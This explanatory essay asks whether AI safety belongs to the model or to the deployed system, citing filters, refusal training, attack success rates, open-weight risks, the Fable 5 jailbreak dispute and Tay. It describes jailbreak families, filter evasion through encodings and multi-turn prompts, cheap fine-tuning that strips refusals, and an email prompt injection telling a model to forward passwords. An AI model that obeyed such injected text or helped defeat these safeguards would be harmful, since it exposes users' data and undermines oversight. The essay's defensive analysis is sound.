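# How AI safety depends on protections outside the model

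## What stands between an attacker and a model

A large language model is a neural network that responds to text with text and, increasingly, with actions on a computer. Hardly anyone uses one directly. A message to ChatGPT or Claude passes through software and rules that the company has put around the network, and the reply passes through more of them. The model is the trained network alone, while the deployed system also includes its filters, account rules, tools and the place where it runs. A surrounding protection is anything outside the model that stops, removes or discourages an attack.

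People judge the safety of an AI product mostly by how often it has given dangerous help, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware for a criminal. A good record may mean that the model declines such requests, or that other protections block most of them before they reach a model that is mediocre at declining. The two cases look the same from outside until someone moves the model to a place with fewer protections.

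Developers try to build safety into the model itself. In refusal training, they give it many harmful requests and reward it for declining, often with human raters scoring the answers. A jailbreak is an input written to defeat this training. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known methods into five families. Some attackers run an optimisation algorithm to find wording that makes the model comply, and some have a second language model write the prompts. Others disguise the request, recast it as a programming task or lead up to it over many turns. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model reads while doing a job for somebody else. Researchers score all of these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a harmful response.

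### The layers in order

A person who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers might seek it from a hosted service, a model that runs on its provider's machines and that users reach over the internet.

Most people who could send such a message never do. Other users of the site would disapprove, the provider might close their paid account, and the police might investigate. Nobody operates this layer as a whole. The provider writes its terms of use, legislators write the criminal law, and no one in particular sets a community's norms. Nobody can observe the layer working either, because logs don't record the people who decide against an attack.

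When a model answers in public, on a social network or in a group chat, the site's moderators may delete a message or the sender's account before the model receives anything. They may have evidence the AI company lacks, such as complaints from other users and the sender's older posts. Moderation usually leaves a record, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires services to publish figures on it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a mix of automatic detection and user reports. State censors also remove content, across a whole country's internet, but they seldom publish what they took down. Moderators don't screen messages sent in a private chat window, although they may already have removed the forum post that contained the jailbreak.

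The provider's servers can also enforce a rate limit, which caps the number of messages or requests an account may send in a given period. The server doesn't need to examine the content of the requests, only to log which account sent each one and when. The cap matters because attackers retry. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50% when they had ten attempts.

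The hospital message now reaches an input filter. A content filter is separate software, often a smaller language model, that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. According to provider documents collected in *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic runs filters called classifiers on its own servers, whereas the guardrails in OpenAI's agent-building kit run inside the customer's application, under rules the customer writes. When Anthropic's classifiers stop a request, the customer's program receives a coded reason, which leaves a record of the block.

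A filter of this kind works from text, so an attacker can try to disguise the meaning. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters decode common disguises such as Base64, cover text inside images and check earlier turns of the conversation, because an attacker can spread the intent over several turns. It still treats filters as one component among several. Filters also block harmless requests, and the model then plays no part in the outcome. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of questions hidden in stories, the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 harmless attempts to put the questions to Claude Fable 5.1. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

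If the filter passes the message, the only protection at that point is the model's refusal training. The model can use the conversation and any instructions the provider has added, but it usually has little information about the sender's other chats. Some versions refuse much more reliably than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

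A model's refusal is only text, and somebody has to recognise it as a refusal. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) mentions a keyword detector that mistook a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties for a refusal. Outsiders have a harder problem, because a filter that blocks a prompt before it reaches the model can send back a stock refusal of its own. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that the person running the test knows that stock sentence and can count the filter's refusals separately from the model's, while someone probing the service from outside cannot easily tell which of them produced the reply.

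Output filters have an advantage because they can inspect the model's answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a system with several stages. While Astra writes, classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers the network computes internally. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and a separate check decides whether to block it. In all conversations, a fast classifier also picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which compares the reply with a list of threats. OpenAI can record the decision made at each stage, and it shared these decisions with outside testers so that they could learn which stage had stopped them.

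The provider reviews the account, often after the reply has gone out. This review covers a longer period than any other layer of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that would not be visible at any single moment. Depending on the case, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, switch it to a more restrictive setting or ban it.

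Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the later period, and the company overturned 42,000 bans. The total includes more than attackers, since the grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* include opening an account from an unsupported location and breaking the terms of service. It also doesn't measure how many people the prospect of a ban deterred.

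### Layered defence and hidden dependence

Safety engineers routinely put several imperfect barriers in a row. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous material from training data, cites James Reason's 1990 work for the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which every slice has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Bengio and colleagues describe four slices for AI: training, safeguards at deployment, monitoring after deployment, and society's capacity to resist or recover from harm.

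In a deliberate layered defence, each layer has been named and tested. OpenAI's account of Astra mostly fits that description. The company ran its main jailbreak tests on the model with the production safeguards off, and says that this "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". It tested the misuse monitor on its own, and had red teams attack the model and safeguards together. For biology, it trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that their failures will be less correlated.

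GPT-5.6 Sol is a clearer example, and its dependence on outside protection was documented openly. OpenAI released it to the public behind classifiers, and in the company's later comparison, about two in five of the cybersecurity jailbreaks worked on it. OpenAI notes that prompts built to break earlier models make those models look worse than they are in ordinary use.

A safety record has a hidden dependence when it rests on a protection around the model that nobody has named or tested. Such protections most likely belong to someone else or leave no log, such as the politeness of a site's users, another company's moderators or a censor. This can happen without anyone misleading anybody, because the engineers may never have run the model anywhere else. That is one suspicion about Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, which was polite in China while its sibling Tay turned abusive on Twitter within a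 day.

Some protections are lost when a model runs outside its developer's control, as happens with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) groups safeguards by how much control they require over the place where the model runs. A developer can remove dangerous knowledge or train the model to refuse, and both measures change the weights, so they remain in downloaded copies. Content filters work only while a trustworthy party runs them between the user and the model, and access rules work only while the provider can shut a user out. Publishing the weights gives up both of these protections and also lets users retrain the model until it stops refusing.

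### Ten thousand intended attacks

A record can conceal a great deal. Suppose 10,000 people each intend to attack a chatbot once during a year.

| Layer | Attacks that reach it | Share it stops | Attacks left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and fear of a ban | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Platform moderation | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| Content filter | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| The model's refusals | 20 | 50% | 10 |

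Ten harmful replies out of 10,000 intended attacks is a 99.9% safety record, but the model contributed very little to it. Of the 9,990 attacks that failed, the model stopped ten. Without the outer layers, all 10,000 messages would reach the same model, and at the same 50% refusal rate it would give 5,000 harmful replies. A model that refused 99% would give 100.

If that better model were behind the original protections, it would receive the same 20 messages and give, on average, one harmful reply every five years, for a record of 99.998%. Customers comparing 99.9% with 99.998% would probably call both products safe, but the worse model is fifty times as dangerous as the better one without the protections.

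The denominator is also doubtful, because nobody counts intended attacks. The provider's logs would start with the 200 messages that reached its filter, and measured against those, the protections' success rate is 95%.

### Why the rates do not simply multiply

The table's arithmetic, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.001, is correct because each layer's rate covers only the attacks that earlier layers let through. The filter stops 90% of the 200 messages that got past the moderators, and the model stops 50% of the 20 that also got past the filter. Operators can measure these rates for their own systems by recording exactly one outcome for each prompt. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* uses four outcomes: blocked at input, refused by the model, blocked at output, and answered.

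Most published figures come from separate tests, in which one team runs a filter on a standard set of harmful prompts and another runs a model on a similar set. A reader who multiplies the two miss rates will underestimate how often harmful prompts get past both if the filter and the model tend to miss the same ones.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports a test of 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of bluntness with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 12 of them when the wording was blunt and 340 when it was indirect, counting a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. Every text filter caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 on the indirect wordings. Monitors that read the model's activations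 did no better. Both the model and its monitors relied on explicit wording as the sign of harm.

Karne's figures illustrate how a monitor affects the refusal rate among the requests it misses. Gemma refused 307 of the 647 indirect requests, or 47%. One of the activation monitors caught 71% of those 307 but only 22% of the 340 that the model answered. These figures imply that the model refused only about 25% of the requests that the monitor missed. The rate is lower because the monitor mostly caught requests that the model refused anyway, and the model itself was unchanged.

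The same effect could distort the estimate in the invented example. If the last 20 messages were harder than average, the model would refuse more than half of the full 10,000, and 5,000 harmful replies would be an overestimate for the model alone. An underestimate is more dangerous, and it can happen when someone applies a refusal rate from a benchmark of blunt requests to the messages that get past a filter. Karne found a partial remedy. Training one filter on all three wordings, with harmless requests reworded in the same way, raised its catch rate on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

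Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that receive the same input. If an attack gets past one with probability p₁ and past the other with probability p₂, it gets past both with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The simple product is the special case ρ = 0. Return to the 200 messages at the invented filter, which passes 10%, and suppose the model would answer half of the 200 if it received them all. With no correlation, 5% get past both and there are ten harmful replies. With a correlation of 0.3 the share is 9.5%, and there are nineteen.

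All this assumes that attacks stay the same, but attackers change them. Xin and colleagues ran established jailbreaks through whole pipelines of filter, model and filter, and found that nearly every jailbreak could be detected by at least one filter. They conclude that tests on the model alone may have overstated the practical danger. That correction is fair, but a service may not use whichever of the six filters works best against a given jailbreak. Against Llama-3.1-8B, a jailbreak that hides the request in a coding task got past OpenAI's moderation filter 76% of the time, Llama Guard 20% of the time and PromptGuard never. Also, the inventors of these jailbreaks had mostly designed them to beat a model, without considering filters.

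In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the attacker knew about the defences. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected model from 2023, because they needed some failures to occur in order to study joint failure. One safeguard, a filter for improbable text, blocked every prompt that ended in a particular machine-generated string but none of the hundred prompts that a search procedure had assembled from fluent sentences.

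The strongest safeguard provided most of the protection, so the researchers also tested the other six without it. Attacks on each of these layers separately had succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. Multiplying the six rates gives about 14%, which is low partly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. A more careful estimate, counting only the harmful requests on which every layer had failed, gave 47%. Attacks on the six layers combined succeeded on 57% of requests. Adding layers also blocked harmless prompts, with the full set of seven rejecting 83 out of 100.

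The strongest safeguard, a guard model, cut attack success from 74% to 3%, but it let through 19% of attacks from a different kind of attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget. The 90% in the invented example could also change, because it describes only the messages people happened to send that year. If one of the twenty people whose messages got past the filter posts the wording on a forum, next year's attackers can start from it.

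## Three views of where safety lies

Researchers disagree about what to call "safe" when an AI product has a good record. Some apply the word to the trained network, because the network may one day run without its protections. Others think nobody can call a network safe or unsafe without knowing who is using it, for what purpose and behind which protections. A third, mixed view is that the right place for a defence depends on the threat. The choice affects what developers test before a release and whom the public should hold responsible when something goes wrong.

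### The model must be safe by itself

The case for this view is simplest with open-weight models, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw after publishing the weights can't recall the copies. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that responsible developers should build safeguards that withstand foreseeable accidents and attacks as well as normal use.

A safety test should then assume the least protected setting that the model could plausibly reach. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit removes a model's safeguards and estimates how much dangerous help the model can give before and after. They call the difference the safety gap. They found little sign of such tests in what the main open-weight developers had published by mid-2025. Alibaba had reported that Qwen-2.5 rarely complied with harmful requests, apparently without anyone trying to break its safeguards, and DeepSeek had reported no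 safety evaluations at all.

A model can also lose its protections by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which even harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. A company might download a model, train it further on its own harmless documents and offer the result to the public. The original developer's tests would then no longer apply to the model the public is using.

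By this argument, good refusals are not enough, because a new owner can train them away. In Dombrowski and colleagues' case study, Llama models without their safeguards complied with up to 95% of dangerous requests, and their knowledge was about the same as before. If a test must also assume that the refusals are gone, a model can pass only if it lacks the knowledge to do the dangerous thing.

Anthropic also considers control over a model's knowledge a more robust protection against misuse, and has tried filtering material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of the training data. But filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. If a vetted biosecurity laboratory needed a model that could discuss advanced virology, the developer would have to train one separately, which Anthropic says would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

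The argument also applies to hosted models, because somebody could steal the weights. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, describes how much now depends on preventing such theft. A company can show either that its system lacks dangerous capabilities or that the system is safe despite having them. Until the spring of 2025, companies said their models lacked the capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, so their case for safety now rested on safeguards.

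Stein-Perlman considers misuse through the official service relatively unimportant. He thinks weight theft and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, are much larger problems, and that the companies are much less prepared for them. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or account rules.

### Safety belongs to the deployed system

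In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The criminal might write that a project deadline is close and the recipient must click to complete some step, as many honest senders do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. Since "phishing emails are just regular emails", a model can't reliably refuse to write them without also refusing to write legitimate ones.

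The criminal doesn't need a jailbreak for any of this. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but their argument concerns misuse in which the model does what its developer trained it to do. They find the same pattern elsewhere. Somebody spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of a true news story and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones did. A student can ask for help with an essay question without mentioning that it is homework.

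If honest and malicious requests read the same, any rule based only on the text will refuse the same share of each. A developer who wanted to refuse 90% of requests for phishing emails would also have to refuse 90% of requests for marketing emails. A more intelligent model wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the person pictured consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, but that refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

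A model without the relevant context can still prevent harm by refusing everyone, if few honest people need what it refuses to provide. Whether to put a defence in the model therefore depends on how much the refusals would hurt honest users, which varies with the kind of misuse.

For most misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor want defences at the places where attackers use the model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They would still use red teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses), but to learn what attackers will soon be able to do, so that the people who run the outside defences have time to prepare. Red teaming can't show that a model is impossible to misuse, because every model can be misused. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this work, since a developer that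 builds a powerful attack with its own model may have to admit that it has no way to prevent it.

They also think it is much easier to identify a malicious account afterward than to judge a single request as it arrives. An account may have sent hundreds of requests, and an investigator can sometimes compare them with a real attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text.

An invented example illustrates how much the extra requests help. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that 20% of attackers' messages are suspicious, compared with 2% of other people's. One suspicious message multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker by ten, which raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.1%. A provider that banned people on this evidence would ban about a thousand honest users for every attacker. If an account has sent 50 messages and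 ten are suspicious, each suspicious message multiplies the odds by ten and each ordinary one by about 0.82, which raises the probability above 99%.

The calculation assumes that honest users all behave alike, but they don't. A security researcher might also send suspicious messages 20% of the time, and her account would look the same as the attacker's. An account history therefore separates attackers from average users more easily than from professionals who ask similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence of how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little about it. Confidence in the general approach has lasted anyway. "Detection is more important than prevention" is one of the theses in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on technical ways to prevent large-scale harm.

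Safety engineers reach a similar position in a different way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on a general model's capabilities and behaviour, and "downstream" for the older practice of judging a product in its context of use. Downstream engineers start with a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. They trace the failures that could produce it, down to component faults such as a sticking valve, and design the system so that no single failure can cause the hazard. They may then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment.

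McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Engineers therefore can't choose the right control without knowing where the robot will work.

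Narayanan and Kapoor use the phishing example to argue for judging the whole system because the model lacks information about what its user intends. McDermid and colleagues' argument would hold even if the model knew everything, because the same behaviour causes different amounts of harm in different places. They note that traditional engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations, while jailbreaks succeed against language models in tens of percent of attempts. They argue that how far that rate is from acceptable depends on the context of use.

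Some made-up figures show why. Suppose 20% of jailbreak attempts on a model succeed. If the model runs inside a scheduling tool that only hospital staff can open, perhaps one conversation in a million contains an attempt, and one in five million ends in a harmful reply. On a public chatbot where one conversation in a thousand contains an attempt, the same model gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 5,000. The hospital tool meets the engineers' target of one in a million, while the chatbot's rate is 200 times too high.

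A general-purpose model has no single context, which is a problem for the downstream approach. Car engineers have a procedure for assessing a component without knowing where it will go, but McDermid and colleagues report from experience that it is difficult. An electric motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and the engineers have to analyse every arrangement. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. Someone who wants the model to be safe by itself can argue that developers should assume a bad context if they can't list them all.

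The system view also extends to people and institutions. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling and compares AI models to the levees that failed during Hurricane Katrina. The authorities later built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. The essay argues that each company can similarly reduce the hazards of its own component without reducing the harm the components produce together. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience as the main approach even to catastrophic risks.

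### Putting each defence where it works best

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with several of their points but rejects their general rule. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. Finding the best place takes skill and careful thought, he writes, and blanket statements that exclude either don't help.

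Narayanan and Kapoor had stated exceptions and denied that work on models is useless, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. But Narayanan and Kapoor start by assuming that defences against misuse belong outside the model unless there is a special reason, whereas O'Keefe wants to decide case by case.

Much of what developers and regulators have published since then is closer to O'Keefe's view. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an association of leading AI companies, treats measures across society as a complement to technical safeguards. The Forum distinguishes safeguards that change a model's parameters from those that work at the system level. It adds a category for helping governments and other organisations build their own defences, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for.

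European regulators have taken a similarly mixed approach. The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies only to providers of the riskiest models and not to AI systems. Yet the companies that sign it accept that they should assess more than the model itself, including the system's architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the measures include refusal training as well as filtering, continuous monitoring and phased access.

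One objection to the mixed view is that nearly everyone agrees defences should go where they work well, but the principle doesn't determine where any particular defence belongs. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a later position paper, is more specific. It separates controls on the training data, changes to the trained network, and guardrails on the deployed system's inputs and outputs. It recommends combining them because each kind has its own typical failures when used alone.

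In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) matches five threats to the measures best suited to each, and no single layer of protection covers all five. Against someone who trains away a model's refusals, he proposes that chips record training runs, developers retest modified models, and those who deploy such models bear product liability. His measures against large-scale misuse include output filters, incident reports and criminal penalties.

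Gomes's proposal for chips would build a protection into the hardware that runs open-weight models, where a user couldn't simply leave it out. The proposal has gaps, some of which he acknowledges. Existing chips would go on running for years without the new hardware. He also cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model. He criticises European rules for overlooking modifications this small, but the first rule he suggests for the chips would record only training runs above a certain size, which would probably exclude a run with ten examples.

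### What a model can know about its user

If the model has to be safe by itself, it needs some way to decide whom to help. A user can say that she is a virologist and explain why she needs the answer, but an attacker can write the same thing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that safety systems that infer context from the content of a request rely on evidence that is easy to fabricate.

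It proposes that the provider verify users, either by confirming that they belong to a particular institution or by running identity checks like those banks use. When the model produces an answer, the system assigns it to a risk category and releases it only if the user has the verification required for that category. A verified user can therefore get an answer that is withheld from an anonymous user who asked exactly the same question.

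Stopping attackers would then no longer require refusing honest people, because the system would no longer decide from the text alone. But the information and the check both come from outside the model, so anyone who ran a copy of the weights on their own computer could skip them. A provider could tell the model directly that a user is verified, but so could anyone running a copy, because the model's information about its context depends on whoever controls the system around it.

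A defender of the model view can accept all this and say that handling the worst dangers doesn't require much context. If very few people have an honest need for detailed help with a weapon, the model can refuse everyone, or the developer can leave out the knowledge. Both measures deny help to more honest users as the topic becomes more ordinary. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped one.

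They wrote this in 2024, and part of their reassurance is now out of date. They said that the information a bioterrorist could get from a model was readily available on the internet, and that the laboratory work was the difficult part. A year and a half later, four leading developers said their models might give extremists substantial help. The missing context is as much of a problem as before, but a wrong answer may now do far more harm, which strengthens the case for blunt refusals on the most dangerous topics.

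### Accidents, prompt injection and unprompted harm

Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, but they don't develop that claim. In a footnote, they exclude prompt injection because it involves a breach of the model's safety properties, and their focus is misuse that doesn't.

Prompt injection is a hard case for the argument from missing context. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise her email, and one of the messages contains an instruction to forward her passwords. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instruction, so the attacker hasn't hidden a fact that it needs. If it forwards the passwords, it has failed to distinguish a command from material it was supposed to summarise, and a better model might not make that mistake. Missing context therefore gives little reason to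 prefer outside defences here. McDermid and colleagues' argument about context of use still applies in full, because the system affects how much damage follows. A model with no access to the passwords and no means of sending email can't forward anything.

Researchers can study some accidents directly in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for accidents caused by relying too heavily on AI for legal or medical advice, and they mention an investigation in which most models often gave wrong answers to questions about elections. An evaluator can tell that a polling date is wrong without knowing the voter's intentions. For other accidents, such as a collision with a robot, whether an error hurts anyone depends on the setting.

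Misalignment differs even more from the phishing example. If the model itself is pursuing a harmful aim, there may be no malicious user or concealed purpose for an account monitor to find. The danger comes from the model, so it would be odd to call it safe in itself. Outside protections could still contain it. Dombrowski and colleagues list tools for this, including probes that check a model's internal states for scheming and trusted models that edit suspicious output.

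McDermid and colleagues are wary of using one AI system to show that another is safe, because both may fail in the same way at the same time (a common mode failure). Two models trained on the same data will probably share limitations, and adapting a model to act as its own guard could carry its weaknesses into the guard. Safety engineers would want the guard to be as different as possible from the system it guards.

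### One architecture behind two sets of controls

These arguments had practical consequences in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) describes the two models as sharing an underlying architecture and differing mainly in their output controls. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with classifiers that block answers in areas such as cybersecurity, and gave a separately vetted group of organisations access to Mythos, which has some of those constraints removed.

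Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak and stressed the strength of its classifier system. Someone who holds the model view could accept that the classifiers worked and still count the episode as a failure if the network complied with a request that its training should have made it refuse. Someone who holds the system view would consider only whether any harmful output got through.

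Days later the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared users could bypass the guardrails, and that Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide. The warning had come from Amazon, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In its *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic defended its layered approach. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or extremely hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch any that succeeded. It was keeping customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

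The company also argued that the jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or gave no help specific to a model of this class. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of comparison to assess marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The government evidently wanted more, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. It restored access to Fable about two weeks after the order, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

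The fix supports the system view, because Anthropic dealt with the reported problem by changing a part outside the model. But it could do so only because it controlled the computers holding the weights. If it had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off in June or made anyone use the new classifier in July. The episode also provides little evidence about how Fable would behave without its classifiers, which a thief or the next host would need to know.

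### The questions in dispute

The remaining disagreement is mostly about facts, starting with how much of a good safety record comes from protections outside the model. For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect email scanners to prevent nearly all of the harm, and wouldn't regard that as a defect in the model. For weapons, anyone who expects the model's weights to escape would worry if outside protections accounted for a large share of the safety record. That share could easily be high for one product and low for another, so neither side can settle the disagreement with a single example.

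It isn't clear that anyone can measure the share. A provider can test a model without its filters, but not without the criminal law or a website's norms. Results are also hard to compare, because some jailbreaks unlock trivial misbehaviour and others a wide range of harmful output. Anthropic noted in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each time a safeguard is triggered as an incident, so that engineers can learn from near misses without waiting for a catastrophe. This would help with filters, but not with attacks that people decide not to attempt.

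Outside protections may also not withstand people trying to beat them. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently prevent all jailbreaks, and thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal one, which would bypass a model's safeguards very broadly. The mixed view is harder to defend if the layers tend to miss the same attacks, or if attackers can open new accounts faster than the provider closes old ones.

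Finally, the sides disagree about what happens when a model moves. McDermid and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that goes from France to Germany, where engineers would have to check whether the road signs differ and whether signs that look the same have the same meaning. A car that goes from the United States to the United Kingdom raises the same questions and must also drive on the other side of the road. Car makers expect to repeat such checks for each country, but a language model can move to a new host in an afternoon, and the new host may not know which protections the old one had. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That could work for companies, but probably not for a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home.

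## Why XiaoIce stayed polite and Tay did not

Ten years before the dispute over Fable, Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay in the United States after a similar one had done well in China. Tay failed within a day. Microsoft had launched the Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce (also called Xiaobing), in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, by its developers Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), describes its persona as an 18-year-old girl, sympathetic and funny, designed to keep people talking. By early 2016 Microsoft put its audience at about 40 million, although reports differ on what that number counts. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that 40 million people were using XiaoIce, while Fortune (2016) reported that it had 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and chatted with 15 million of them.

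Microsoft released Tay, which imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to praise Hitler and call feminism a cancer. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. A week later the company accidentally switched it back on while working on the program, and it spammed hundreds of followers (Snopes, 2016).

Lee apologised on Microsoft's blog on 25 March. He explained that XiaoIce's success had made the company wonder whether a similar bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". He didn't claim that XiaoIce's good manners had shown Tay to be safe. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* recounts the precautions Lee listed: extra filters, user studies with diverse groups, and stress tests under a variety of conditions. Lee blamed a coordinated attack by "a subset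 of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, but he didn't say what it was.

People who volunteer for a user study probably don't behave like people trying to embarrass a large company. If few hostile users had talked to XiaoIce in two years, its logs would also have contained few attacks for Microsoft's engineers to test. So XiaoIce's record could have misled the engineers even though nobody treated it as proof of safety.

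### Censors and cautious users

Days after Tay's shutdown, Peter Bright suggested in Ars Technica that China's controls on social media might have protected XiaoIce. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes him at length. He wrote that censors and technical measures keep Chinese social media within political limits, that users restrain themselves because they could lose their accounts, and that this "may well protect the bot". In his view, nobody could teach XiaoIce about the Tiananmen Square massacre because the censors would delete the messages. He offered this explanation as a tempting intuition and expected that researchers were still working out the answer.

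Fortune similarly guessed that local watchdogs would probably shut down anyone who trolled XiaoIce, and added that the bot had learned its language from a heavily censored web. Censorship could therefore have helped by removing hostile messages, discouraging people from sending them, or keeping abuse out of the text XiaoIce learned from, and the bot's logs would not have shown any of this.

If Bright was right, few provocations should have reached XiaoIce, and it should have handled those that did badly. The available tests don't fit his account well. In November 2016, Lui wrote in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* that reporters had asked XiaoIce about Tiananmen and used a mocking nickname for President Xi Jinping. The questions reached XiaoIce, which gave evasive or irrelevant answers. When it received a message about toppling the Communist Party,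 it replied, "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." Microsoft confirmed that it had "implemented filtering on a range of topics" but did not say which ones.

Bright's example, Tiananmen, is also an event the Chinese state wants people to forget, while Tay's worst tweets were racist, sexist and antisemitic. Censors who delete every mention of Tiananmen might be far less thorough with insults about women. The fear of losing an account could discourage both kinds of post, but it would have to discourage almost everyone. Even if only one user in 100,000 were willing to take the risk, that would be 400 people in an audience of 40 million.

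A few determined users can flood a bot with abuse. The developer of another English-language bot, part of a game called *Bot or Not?*, wrote that "a handful of people" had spammed it with racist messages, according to NDTV. His experience supports the idea that developers should expect attacks on any bot they release on the open English-language internet. Although his users hadn't become any kinder, he at least partly fixed the problem by removing the slurs and having the game mildly troll anyone who tried to reintroduce them.

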